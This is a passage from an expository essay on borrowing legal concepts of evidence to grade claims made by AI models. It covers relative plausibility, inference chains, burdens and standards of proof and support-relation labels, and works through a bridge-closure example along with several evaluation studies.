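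Accuracy figures are still useful when they describe how well someone reads the relevant evidence. Smith points out that eyewitness testimony does not become merely statistical evidence when its reliability rate is measured. He makes a similar point about *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.*, where a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks, the same proportion as in the bus example, but the logo was on the truck that did the damage. An evaluator with a known error rate likewise has evidence about a claim if it has compared that claim with the closure notice.

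Whether evidence supports a claim also depends on how the claim is worded. The bus statistic justifies "a Blue-Bus bus probably caused the accident", but it does not normally support the same claim without "probably". When a model includes "probably", an evaluator should grade the qualified claim rather than the unqualified one.

A competing solution to the paradoxes relies on sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive to a claim if the evidence would have been different had the claim been false. David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre argue that eyewitness testimony has this property and market share does not. Smith replies that a witness might have been ready to lie about the bus whatever its color, and then even true testimony would not be sensitive. The court cannot tell from the evidence before it whether the testimony is sensitive. The same objection applies to an evaluator that sees only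 the documents.

DNA evidence is a harder case for Smith. Suppose the police search a database for DNA found at a crime scene and match it to someone with no other known link to the crime. A coincidental match may be extremely unlikely, but it would need no special explanation, so the match alone does not give normic support for guilt. Some courts have still convicted people on little more than this. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if such a match fails the test, virtually all other trial evidence fails it too. Evaluators face a similar problem when they search a large archive for a name, because the person they find may just happen to share it.

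### The probabilists' replies

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* argues that the two theories are compatible because they describe different levels of the same task. Relative plausibility describes the task as comparing explanations, much as one can say that a program sorts numbers without saying how. Probability supplies a method, in which the plausibility of one explanation relative to another is the ratio of their probabilities. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, also finds relative plausibility consistent with probabilistic theories and considers it an attractive description of fact-finding.

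The ratio can mislead if it includes only one rival. In the traffic light example, the ratio of red to green is 1.4 to 1, although the light was probably not red. An evaluator can fix this by comparing the claim with all its rivals together, as Pardo and Allen recommend.

The paper also shows how to quantify explanatory criteria. An evaluator can penalize a complicated explanation, such as one in which six unconnected people commit a murder together. It can assess related items of evidence jointly instead of one at a time. When important evidence is missing, the evaluator can weaken the likelihood ratio by raising it to a power between 0 and 1.

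That last adjustment does not solve the blue bus paradox. If the market share counts as a likelihood ratio of 9, raising it to the power 0.5 reduces it to 3. No positive power reduces it to 1, so a court that began with even odds would still find the company liable. A probabilist could say instead that 90 percent is the wrong probability for this accident, perhaps because a plaintiff with a good case would usually have found better evidence. That is reasonable for real lawsuits, but it does not help when the example stipulates that no better evidence exists.

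In *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, Wittlin points out that neither relative plausibility nor probabilism has an objective way to measure the strength of evidence. Wittlin, like Schwartz and Sober, also argues that comparing explanations does not avoid the conjunction problem.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Pardo and Allen cite research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors build stories that explain the evidence and choose among them. This research does not show that the method gives more accurate verdicts than probabilities would. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, is inclined to accept Allen and Pardo's theory but criticizes their later defense of it for offering no testable hypotheses and no data.

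The two approaches are easy to combine. An evaluator can ask what else would explain the documents, then use probabilities to check whether its judgments are consistent.

### How circumstantial inference works

To compare explanations, an evaluator needs to know how each document bears on them. Circumstantial evidence reaches a claim through general assumptions about how the world works. For the bridge, one line of reasoning is:

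1. **Item of evidence:** the weather log records a storm on Monday night.
2. **Generalization:** storms like this one often damage bridges.
3. **Intermediate conclusion:** the storm damaged the bridge.
4. **Generalization:** towns usually close damaged bridges.
5. **Final claim:** storm damage closed the bridge.

The reasoning also assumes that the log is accurate. None of the three documents states either generalization, so a model that writes "storm damage closed the bridge" has supplied both from elsewhere. An evaluator who sets out the steps can see which assumptions to question. The first generalization is doubtful if the storm was mild, and the second matters less if the town had already planned to close the bridge.

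The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore developed a way to chart such reasoning in 1913. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) explains that the analyst first writes a numbered "key list" of the evidence, the intermediate conclusions and the final claims. Wigmore also recommended writing down the generalization that justifies each step. The analyst then draws a chart with lines running upward from the evidence to the conclusions, and marks the lines with symbols showing how strong each step is. Wigmore had no method for combining these strengths.

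Schum and his colleague Jay Kadane used these charts, along with probabilities, to study the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists convicted of murder in Massachusetts in 1921. Of the 395 items of evidence they collected, 164 bore directly on what the prosecution had to prove. The other 231 were ancillary, meaning they affected the strength of a step in the reasoning.

One prosecution witness, Pelser, said he had looked out of a factory window and seen Sacco at the scene. A coworker testified that when the shots were fired, several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench. Pelser's location is not by itself evidence of who fired, but it strongly affects whether he could have seen Sacco.

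Schum also uses ancillary evidence to explain where the probabilities come from. A murder happens once, so the analyst can't count how often such witnesses were right about it and instead judges Pelser's reliability from what is known about him and his position. For the bridge, the most useful ancillary document would be an earlier inspection report. If engineers had found the bearing intact on Monday afternoon, wear would be a much weaker explanation for the crack.

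### Chains and strands

A chain of reasoning supports its conclusion only if every step holds. Suppose a chain has three steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 if the steps before it hold. The probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. For that probability to reach 0.95, each step would need a probability of about 0.983. If a step fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support.

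Independent items of evidence have the opposite effect, because each one adds support. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each item of evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first item raises the odds to 1 to 1, the second to 4 to 1 and the third to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

| Number of steps or items | Chain, each step at 0.8 | Independent strands, each with a ratio of 4 |
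|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

This calculation works only if the items of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. Three newspaper articles copied from one press release count as one item, because if the press release is wrong, all three will repeat the error. The probability therefore stays at 0.50, but an evaluator that counts the articles separately will reach 0.94.

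Items of evidence can also overlap without being copies. Another prosecution witness, Wade, said only that he had seen a man who looked like Sacco. Schum shows that if Pelser were perfectly credible, Wade's testimony would add nothing, because if Sacco was there, then someone who looked like Sacco was there. Wade's testimony matters only to the extent that Pelser may be wrong.

Some systems use a weakest-link rule, which rates a chain of inferences by its least certain step. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that helps intelligence analysts build charts like Wigmore's. In one example, a source reports that a sect has a member with a chemistry degree, and the question is whether the sect has the expertise to make chemical weapons. The report is "very likely" true (80 to 95 percent), and if it is true, the sect is "likely" to have the expertise (55 to 70 percent).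 Co-Arg takes the lower of the two ratings and calls the conclusion "likely". Multiplying the same ranges gives 44 to 67 percent, so the conclusion might be more likely false than true.

The weakest-link rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't lower the grade for longer chains. A chain of ten steps at 0.8 would still get 0.8, although the probability that all ten hold is only about 0.11 if the steps are independent. Some AI systems already use the rule that a conclusion cannot be graded above its weakest premise. That rule is safe as an upper limit but too generous as a final grade.

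Chains of support often break in ordinary documents. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o-mini to check claims in 1,485 Wikipedia biographies. The body of the article did not support 19.3 percent of the claims in the introduction, and the cited sources did not support 26.5 percent of the claims checked in the body. If the two links were independent, about 59 percent of claims that depended on both would be fully supported. In practice, most chains never reached a cited source, because 82 percent of the introductory claims relied on sentences in the body that had no citation.

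Walden and colleagues also found that search tools became much worse at retrieving the evidence when a claim depended on two or three sentences instead of one. An evaluator may therefore reject a well-supported inference because it never found one of the supporting sentences.

### Two borrowings outside the courts

In *Circumstantial-Evidence-Based Judgment for Software Effort Estimation*, Li, O'Brien and Zhang (2013) apply the legal distinction between direct and circumstantial evidence to predicting how much work a software project will take. They treat the effort that similar past projects took as direct evidence, which gives a numerical estimate. Their circumstantial evidence is general experience, such as the rule that more complex projects take more effort. They use this experience to compare two designs for connecting web services, and infer that the more complex one will take more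 work, but not how much more.

The legal terms fit this method only loosely. The effort a new project will take has to be inferred from a past one, so a court would not call the past project direct evidence. Wigmore would have called the rule about complexity a generalization. Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a worked example but do not test its predictions. The method does suggest a useful option for evaluators, who may be able to say that one claim has better support than another when they cannot give either a reliable probability.

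Ibs and Potyka (2020), in *Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation*, built a formal model of criminal trials in which each item of direct evidence can count against the defendant by itself, while motive and opportunity count together. In one setting, motive and opportunity each have a weight of 0.4. A strong motive alone can then lower the belief in innocence from 1 to no less than 0.6, and the two together can lower it to 0.2. To represent the presumption of innocence, the model always outputs the highest belief in innocence that the evidence allows.

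Direct evidence can be weak in this model. In one example, a robbery victim recognizes a masked man by his voice and build. Ibs and Potyka class this as direct evidence but give it a small weight because the defendant's build is average. The identification lowers the belief in his innocence from 0.91 to 0.80, which is far from enough to convict him.

The model can also limit double counting. If two cameras film the same person from different angles, each can have a weight of 0.5, so a resemblance on only one camera gives at most 0.5 support. An evaluator could weight articles from the same news agency the same way. However, the modeler sets the weights by judgment, and Ibs and Potyka do not test them against real verdicts.

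### Grading the bridge claim by its rivals

If the only evidence is the weather log, the closure notice and the engineer's note, storm damage is a good explanation because it connects the storm, the crack and the closure the next morning. The main rival is wear, which would explain the crack and the closure but would make the timing of the storm a coincidence. Planned work would explain the closure, but no document mentions any. An evaluator could reasonably accept the claim on a preponderance of the evidence, but should not accept it beyond reasonable doubt, because bearings do wear out and the note gives no date for the crack.

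The maintenance schedule makes planned work a much stronger rival explanation. Planned work accounts for both the closure and its date, and the crack may even be why the work was scheduled. The storm needs no explanation, since storms happen anyway. But if storm damage closed the bridge, the schedule lists the same day only by coincidence.

| Standard | Three documents | With the schedule |
|---|---|---|
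| Preponderance of the evidence | Accept: storm damage is the best explanation | Do not accept: planned work is at least as good |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Do not accept: wear is not clearly worse | Do not accept |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Do not accept: wear is plausible | Do not accept |

With the schedule included, the claim still passed the preponderance standard in the threshold calculation. That result depends on the assumption that the entry for Tuesday was three times as probable if something other than storm damage closed the bridge as it was if storm damage did. With any ratio above four, the claim's probability would have fallen below 0.5.

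Three seems too low when the rivals are considered separately. Suppose the town plans work on this bridge about one day in thirty. The schedule would then almost certainly have an entry for Tuesday if planned work closed the bridge, but the chance of an entry would be only about 1 in 30 if storm damage or wear closed it. On those assumptions, three is right only if planned work accounted for about 7 percent of the rivals' total probability before anyone found the schedule.

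The evaluator should also find out when the town wrote the schedule. If the town wrote it before Monday, the closure was probably planned before the storm. If the town wrote it on Tuesday morning, the entry may be for repairs to storm damage, and the schedule would support the claim. If nobody can find the date and the two explanations remain equally good, the claim fails under Pardo and Allen's rule for ties.

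## The view that the burden of proof matters most

On the third view, the most useful thing evaluators can borrow from law is the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when two explanations of the evidence are equally good. A court has this rule because comparing the explanations again would not produce a verdict, and the rule is fixed before the case begins. An evaluator would likewise choose a default verdict before weighing any documents.

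Linna and Linna call the burden of proof "a sophisticated mechanism for managing epistemic uncertainty". Each party must usually prove its own claims, but there are exceptions for weaker parties, such as consumers, and courts can consider how hard it is to prove that something did not happen. The details vary by country and branch of law.

### Presumptions and shifts of the burden

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, note that no agreed theory of burdens exists. In their account, evidence meets the burden of production when it would establish the claim if nobody argued against it. The argument meets the burden of persuasion only if it also prevails over the surviving counterarguments by at least the margin the standard of proof requires.

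The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence that the defendant killed someone and meant to. A defendant who claims self-defense must produce some evidence of it, or the claim fails. Once there is such evidence, the prosecution must persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defense. If the prosecution fails to do so, the court acquits.

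A presumption is a conclusion that a court accepts until someone produces evidence against it. The presumption of innocence is the best known, but other presumptions start from a proven fact. American courts, for example, commonly presume that a properly addressed and mailed letter arrived, so a recipient who denies receiving it must produce some evidence. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. If both sides produce evidence and the question remains undecided, the party that relied on the presumption loses.

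Evaluators also need presumptions. They might presume that a dated official notice is accurate until someone finds a reason to doubt it, such as a second notice with a different date. Without such a rule, a model would have to prove that each of its sources was reliable, and each proof would need more sources.

### Proof standards in logic

Researchers in AI and law have formalized these rules. In 2009 Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton proposed a model in which each argument has a weight. Let F be the weight of the strongest argument for a claim and G the weight of the strongest argument against it.

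| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument supports the claim |
| Preponderance of the evidence | F is greater than G |
| Clear and convincing evidence | F is also above a fixed minimum, and exceeds G by a fixed margin |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | G is also below a fixed maximum |

Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so several weak arguments cannot add up to a strong one. This avoids counting copied evidence twice, but ignores the extra support from independent evidence.

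Guido Governatori later restated these standards in defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule can override a rule's conclusion. Governatori and Maher (2017) explain in *Annotated Defeasible Logic* that each standard corresponds to a variant of the logic. The variants differ in how they treat disputed evidence.

Suppose one piece of evidence suggests that a defendant was responsible for a crime, and an equally reliable piece suggests the opposite. The law presumes innocence unless someone proves responsibility. Under ambiguity blocking, the conflict leaves responsibility unproven, so the presumption applies and the defendant is not guilty. Under ambiguity propagation, the doubt about responsibility carries over to the question of guilt, so neither guilt nor innocence can be established. Governatori argues that ambiguity propagation, the more cautious of the two, better matches proof beyond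 reasonable doubt.

The difference matters when a second decision depends on the first. Governatori and Maher add a rule that compensates people found innocent after a wrongful accusation. Under ambiguity blocking, the defendant receives compensation even though the evidence was evenly split. Under ambiguity propagation, the court cannot decide about compensation at all. They solve this by requiring proof of innocence beyond reasonable doubt before the compensation rule applies, and refusing compensation otherwise.

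If a claim fails only because nobody proved it, its opposite has not been established, so an evaluator should not use that opposite as a premise when grading another claim. Labeling the failed claim "unproven" rather than "false" makes clear that it was not disproved.

### An argument whose outcome depends on the burden

Calegari and Sartor model the burden of persuasion in two stages. The first stage labels every argument accepted, rejected or undecided on the evidence alone. The second stage applies the burden and can relabel only the undecided arguments, so moving the burden cannot overturn a conclusion that the evidence has already settled.

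In one example, a patient has suffered harm. The law makes a doctor liable for harm unless the doctor was not negligent, and a doctor who followed the medical guidelines was not negligent. The evidence conflicts on whether this doctor followed them. After the first stage, the harm is the only accepted fact.

In an example from Calegari and Sartor, a doctor must show that she was not negligent. Her argument is doubtful, so it fails and she is liable. If the patient had to prove negligence instead, the doctor would not be liable under the same rules.

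| Question | No burden | Burden on the doctor | Burden on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor follow the guidelines? | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Was the doctor negligent? | Undecided | Yes | No |
| Is the doctor liable? | Undecided | Yes | No |

In this version of the model, the court can treat the doctor as negligent without knowing whether she followed the guidelines. Calegari and Sartor describe an alternative in which a court that accepts a conclusion must also accept the steps leading to it. The first version suits evaluators better because it does not treat a default as a finding about what happened.

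To meet the burden of proof, an argument must also leave no unresolved doubt about any of its steps. If the prosecution's case against self-defense depends on a witness who may be unreliable, it fails even if nobody directly contradicts its conclusion. Likewise, the argument for a model's claim does not meet the burden if even one step is doubtful.

The kind of burden can matter as much as who bears it. Governatori and Maher describe someone who injured a weaker person and says that person had threatened him. Nobody can establish whether the threat was real. In their model, a civil court needs only a credible argument that the injury was unjustified, and the difference in strength provides one. A criminal court needs an argument that the claim of a threat does not defeat, so he is liable in the civil case but not in the criminal one.

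### Default rules in four evaluation systems

Some systems already have rules that work like burdens of proof. For example, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. An evaluating model then decided whether the quotation supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. If the evaluator cannot choose between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. Its instructions limit this rule to "a true toss-up" so that it does not become a general bias.

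This is close to a burden of persuasion on the model that wrote the claim. Two human annotators checked 70 of the evaluator's verdicts; one disagreed with 6 and the other with 8. In every disagreement, the evaluator gave the claim less credit than the human did. The tie rule may partly explain this, but the evaluator's definition of full support is also strict, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

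The same system imposes a burden of production, because support counts only if the model quotes it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues then had a model look for the missing support in the guideline sections that Opus had read, and adding those passages raised the share of supported claims to 85.1 percent. Whether most of the claims count as supported therefore depends on whether Opus or the checker has to find the supporting passages.

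*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* sets a heavier burden of production. A claim can earn the top grade, "verified", only if a tool has retrieved the data from the source and the proof checker Lean has accepted every step from the data to the claim. A model's own guesses can start no higher than "plausible". Outdated or conflicting evidence can lower a grade, but no grade can be raised. If no proof passes, the system abstains.

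In a test on 120 claims about tables, the system abstained on 2.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 5.0 percent with a Claude Opus model. It mistranslated another 3.3 and 1.7 percent, respectively, into Lean's formal language. The burden of proof does not protect against that error, since a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes. The test measured the whole system, so the effect of the grade rule alone is unknown.

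*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) describes a contract review system that makes it harder to add a finding than to keep one. A model first reads a contract and marks each of 41 types of clause as present or absent. Other AI roles then debate each result, and a Verifier searches the contract independently. Changing "absent" to "present" requires both the Verifier's confirmation and agreement in the debate. The Verifier alone can block a change from "present" to "absent". If the debate deadlocks, an Arbiter keeps the first reading unless there is strong evidence against it.

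The fourth system is the fact-checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. It defaults to "not enough information" when the evaluating model has not backed its verdict with a sufficiently confident passage, or has not reported that the evidence covers a "supported" claim. Two further rules can trigger the same default:

- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
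- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second check asks whether the passages establish who said it, what they said and when.

All four papers justify their rules on practical grounds rather than legal burdens. Zhang and colleagues want busy clinicians to be able to check a claim on the spot. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* presents its grades as a tool for governing AI, because an organization can decide whether to accept anything below "verified". The fact-checking paper uses the phrase "standard of proof" in passing, but describes its rules as a conservative policy.

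Yadav and Gurugubelli work on legal documents, yet they base the asymmetry on measured error rates. In the categories with the most errors, the models they tested tended to invent clauses more often than they missed them. Basing the burden on these rates weighs each error by how common it is rather than by how much harm it does, and the two can conflict. They point out that where a missed obligation creates liability, a model that invents obligations is safer than one that omits them, because a reviewer can see an invented obligation and delete it.

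### What strict defaults cost

A stricter default should reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections, but the contract system reduced both. On 120 contracts, its false acceptance rate fell from 15.4 to 8.4 percent, and its false rejection rate fell from 15.8 to 14.4 percent. However, these results come from a single run, and the debate, the independent search and the stricter rule for additions were all introduced together. The search may have found clauses that the rule alone would have left out.

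Another result in the same paper shows the drawback of caution more clearly. Of four models that Yadav and Gurugubelli tested without the debate, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall accuracy in detecting clauses and seldom reported one that did not exist. Its rate of false acceptances, 7.7 percent, was the lowest of the four. But it missed 52.8 percent of the numeric clauses, such as caps on liability, so a lawyer who relied on it would often not learn that a contract had a cap.

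The fact-checking paper provides the most direct measurement, because it records each verdict before and after the rules apply. On 293 claims, with a small open model as the evaluator, the rules changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of those 24 verdicts had been correct before the change. Of the 14 that had been wrong, five became correct and nine were still wrong. On the 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

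Accuracy counts every wrong label equally, so it may undervalue a cautious rule. The 24 changes removed 14 wrong verdicts but added 19 unnecessary abstentions. If a wrong verdict is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary abstention, the rules were worth having despite the lower accuracy.

The check on reporting words did most of the damage. It changed ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. It reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. In five other cases, the evaluating model concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted and rated the passages as refuting it, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because of this contradiction, the rules changed the label to "not enough information", although the evidence clearly refuted the claim.

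These mistakes come from applying a default to questions the evidence had already settled. In Calegari and Sartor's model, the burden affects only what the evidence leaves undecided. A fact-checker could follow the same order by correcting verdicts that contradict its own reasoning before applying its default. Using the passage ratings to correct the verdict would have given the right label in all five cases.

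The effect also depends on the evaluator. The paper reports a repeat of the test in which ten models read identical evidence and the rules omitted the check on reporting words. These rules removed 57 correct verdicts and 57 wrong ones. One model gained four correct verdicts overall, while another lost 15, mostly because it often reported that the evidence did not fully cover a claim it had called supported.

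A default can also fail to apply when it should. Linna and Linna argue that a decision-maker must recognize that the evidence is insufficient to use a burden of proof, and language models are often overconfident. The fact-checking results are consistent with this. Of 65 Wikipedia claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the system labeled 49 correctly when given small collections of evidence, most of which held nothing on the subject. With all of Wikipedia to search, it labeled only 14 correctly, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The paper did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified. Still, a default for insufficient evidence has little effect if the evaluator finds a passage that looks relevant and assumes it settles the question.

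How much the burden matters also depends on the standard of proof. Under the preponderance standard, moving the burden changes the verdict only when the two sides are exactly even. Under a standard of 0.95, if the model has the burden, its claim stands only if its probability is above 0.95. If the challenger has the burden, the claim stands unless its probability is below 0.05. Moving the burden therefore changes the verdict on every claim with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Since the burden can matter most only if the standard is strict, an evaluator has to choose the two together.

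### A party with nothing to lose

A burden of proof works in court partly because the parties want to win. A plaintiff who will lose without a document has a reason to look for it. A language model loses nothing when an evaluator rejects its claim, and the person who relied on the claim bears the consequences.

A model can still respond to a burden if its instructions state one. Zhang and colleagues first asked models for a short quotation with each claim. When they asked instead for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, the rate of full support among claims with an accurate quotation rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 54.0 percent. The requirement produced more evidence even though the models had no stake in the outcome, but many claims still lacked full support.

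Some legal reasons for placing the burden on one side are also good reasons to place it on the model by default. The model made the claim and had the documents available when it did so. The reader is usually the weaker party, with less time to search and no record of how the model reached its answer.

Claims that something is absent need a different rule. If a model writes that a 200-page report never mentions asbestos, it cannot quote a passage that proves this, but it could show that it searched the whole report for asbestos and related terms. The burden of production would then shift to the challenger, who could refute the claim with one passage that mentions asbestos.

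A burden of proof is still needed when an evaluator abstains. A pharmacist who reads "not enough information" about whether two medicines are safe together must still decide whether to dispense them. The evaluator has left the pharmacist to choose the default, and the pharmacist may be better placed to do so.

### Grading the bridge claim with different burdens

Suppose the maintenance schedule for the bridge is undated, and the evidence for and against "Storm damage closed the bridge" is evenly balanced once the schedule is included. The verdict then depends on who has the burden of persuasion.

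| Standard | Burden on | Three documents | With the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The model | Accept | Do not accept |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The challenger | Accept | Accept |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The model | Do not accept | Do not accept |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The challenger | Accept | Accept |

If the challenger bears the burden, the claim stands in every row, because the documents do not rule out that the storm closed the bridge. This would be a poor rule for most uses of a language model, because a model could write any number of plausible causes and each would stand until someone disproved it.

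Putting every burden on the model has the opposite problem, since a challenger could keep listing other causes and demand an answer to each. As a compromise, the self-defense rule would require the model to persuade the evaluator that storm damage closed the bridge, and the challenger to produce some evidence for any rival explanation. The model would have to address wear, because the engineer's note records a cracked bearing. It could ignore planned work until someone finds the schedule, since no other document mentions any.

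If the model cannot prove its claim, the evaluator should label the claim "unproven". That label would not establish that planned work closed the bridge. A model that wrote "Planned work closed the bridge" would also have the burden of proving it, and that claim would also fail if the evidence were evenly balanced.

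## The view that other frameworks describe support better

Thresholds, rival explanations and burdens of proof all lead to a verdict on whether to accept a claim. On the fourth view, readers often need to know where the claim came from. Someone who learns that "Storm damage closed the bridge" passes the preponderance standard still doesn't know whether a document states the claim or a model inferred it, and so doesn't know what to check.

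### The case against organizing evaluation around proof

A standard of proof is a rule about when to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection to setting the standard by how much harm errors would do. The harm of convicting an innocent person is a reason to be careful about convicting, but it is not evidence that this defendant is innocent. L. Jonathan Cohen similarly distinguished believing a statement from accepting it as a premise for deciding what to do in a particular context. A resident and an insurer can therefore agree completely about what the bridge documents show and still reach different verdicts.

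A verdict can also hide differences between accepted claims. Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial systems a report on a fictional company, Acme, whose total revenue was $847.2 million, and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with the surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. All four answers would meet a strict standard of proof, but only the fourth contains an assumption the reader may want to question.

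The problem is worse for a question such as "Is Acme doing well?" The answer depends on what counts as doing well, which might be revenue growth or the report's own praise for the company's resilience. A high probability of support would not show the reader which criterion the model used.

The kind of support also affects how long a claim takes to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared systems whose answers ranged from direct quotations to free rewriting with added material. As answers moved further from the sources' wording, people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. But people rated the freer answers as much as 200 percent more useful. Restricting models to quotations would therefore make their answers less useful. Labels could instead direct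 readers to the sentences that need the most checking.

Courts also have aims that an evaluator may not share, such as fairness between the people who appear before them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Ronald Dworkin's argument that accused persons have a right to consistent treatment of the risk of wrongful conviction, which counts against changing the criminal standard from case to case. Claims about a film involve no such right, so an evaluator can set a different standard for each use. Fairness does matter when the claims concern people. For example, an evaluator checking summaries of job applications should not demand stronger evidence of one applicant's experience than of another's.

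Courts also need to finish cases. Haack's *Irreconcilable Differences?* contrasts scientific inquiry, where any consensus is tentative, with courts, where values and time constrain the search for truth. An evaluator can relabel the bridge claim whenever someone finds another document, but a court can't easily reopen a case each time.

These differences weaken the case for copying the three named standards, though readers still need some rule about when to accept a claim.

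### Labeling the kind of support

Sarkar and colleagues propose labeling how a statement relates to its source. These *support relations* include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an assumption, and a statement can have more than one.

Suppose the source is "The cat sat on the mat". "It sat on the mat" is a partial paraphrase. The claim that the cat is able to sit is a deduction, because it must be true if the source is. The claim that an animal sat on the mat depends on the background assumption that a cat is an animal. Induction goes beyond what the source guarantees, such as a model's claim that the cat usually sits on the mat, based on several reports of it there.

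The proposal draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument, which divides an argument into six parts. For the bridge, they might be:

- **Claim:** storm damage closed the bridge.
- **Grounds:** the weather log, the closure notice and the engineer's note.
- **Warrant:** when a bridge with a cracked bearing closes the morning after a storm, storm damage is usually the reason.
- **Backing:** records of earlier closures that followed this pattern.
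- **Qualifier:** "probably".
- **Rebuttal:** unless the town had already planned to close the bridge.

The grounds and the claim are usually visible in an answer, but the warrant often isn't. The warrant plays the same role as a generalization in one of Wigmore's charts. Sarkar and colleagues find the model attractive because it makes this link between evidence and claim explicit. The model also suggests how to tell some relations apart, since a deduction needs a warrant with no exceptions, while an induction can rely on one that usually holds.

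Another starting point is the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversational implicature, the meaning readers infer beyond what a writer literally states. If an inspector reports that some of a bridge's bearings passed, most readers will conclude that others did not, because an inspector who knew that all had passed would normally have written "all". The report does not entail this, since "some passed" is still true if all did. A set of support relations needs a category for such inferences.

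The paper is a research proposal, so it has no test results. Sarkar and colleagues plan to collect possible relations from earlier work and merge them into a small set. Trained annotators must be able to tell the merged relations apart, and each distinction must matter for some practical use, such as showing readers where a statement came from. The researchers would then write definitions, counterexamples and decision rules, and add the new labels to existing hallucination datasets. People would first label a sample to reveal which relations they confuse. The researchers would then test how well leading models match the human labels.

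They worry mainly that the relations will multiply. Almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise, so the category for assumptions could split endlessly or absorb the others. Even deducing that the cat is able to sit from the fact that it sits needs the premise that whatever sits is able to. A very detailed set of relations would be hard to apply consistently, and a very abstract one would not help readers.

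### What earlier datasets show

Some earlier research had already classified kinds of positive support, although Sarkar and colleagues write that it had classified only kinds of error. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) traced about 5,200 English and Chinese sentences to their sources and labeled each link as quotation, compression, inference or other.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, used the first three of these labels to train a model that cites its sources and names the relation as it writes. They compared it with 14 other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Compression and inference were much harder than quotation. The trained model scored 51 out of 100 for matching the reference citations, and the best of the others scored 45. A match required the right document, sentence and relation, so we can't tell from the scores how many errors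 came from the relation alone. In one error that Wei and colleagues describe, the model found relevant evidence but named the wrong relation.

Newer models may do better, but this pattern counts against the proposal. The models labeled inferences much less reliably than quotations, yet readers need more help with inferences because they can check a quotation quickly without a label.

The two datasets also show how hard it is to draw boundaries between categories. Zhu and colleagues count a paraphrase as compression, but Wei and colleagues count a close paraphrase as quotation. Both datasets group deduction, induction and support that depends on an assumption under "inference", the category that most needs dividing if the aim is to show readers where to be careful.

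### Authority instead of proof

Taranukhin and Shwartz also borrow from law, but they take the idea of authority. A lawyer who states a rule must be able to cite something with the power to establish it, such as a statute or a binding decision. They argue that evaluators should judge a legal claim by whether an authority licenses it, a relation they call *legal warrant*.

They write this relation as W(c, a, k), where c is the claim, a is the authority, and k is the legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. If an answer offers no authority, the evaluator records its absence. A claim has warrant only if the authority meets five conditions:

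- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the status that the answer gives it, so a dissenting opinion presented as binding law would fail.

The evaluator checks only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does or how the user sees the risks.

In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the answer is wrong. A user who read it on day 40 might abandon an appeal they could still file.

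A citation check would pass this answer because the rule exists and concerns appeal deadlines. Comparing the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days" with the rule would not catch the error either. If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer would have had warrant, so the label depends on the user's situation as well as the text of the answer and its source.

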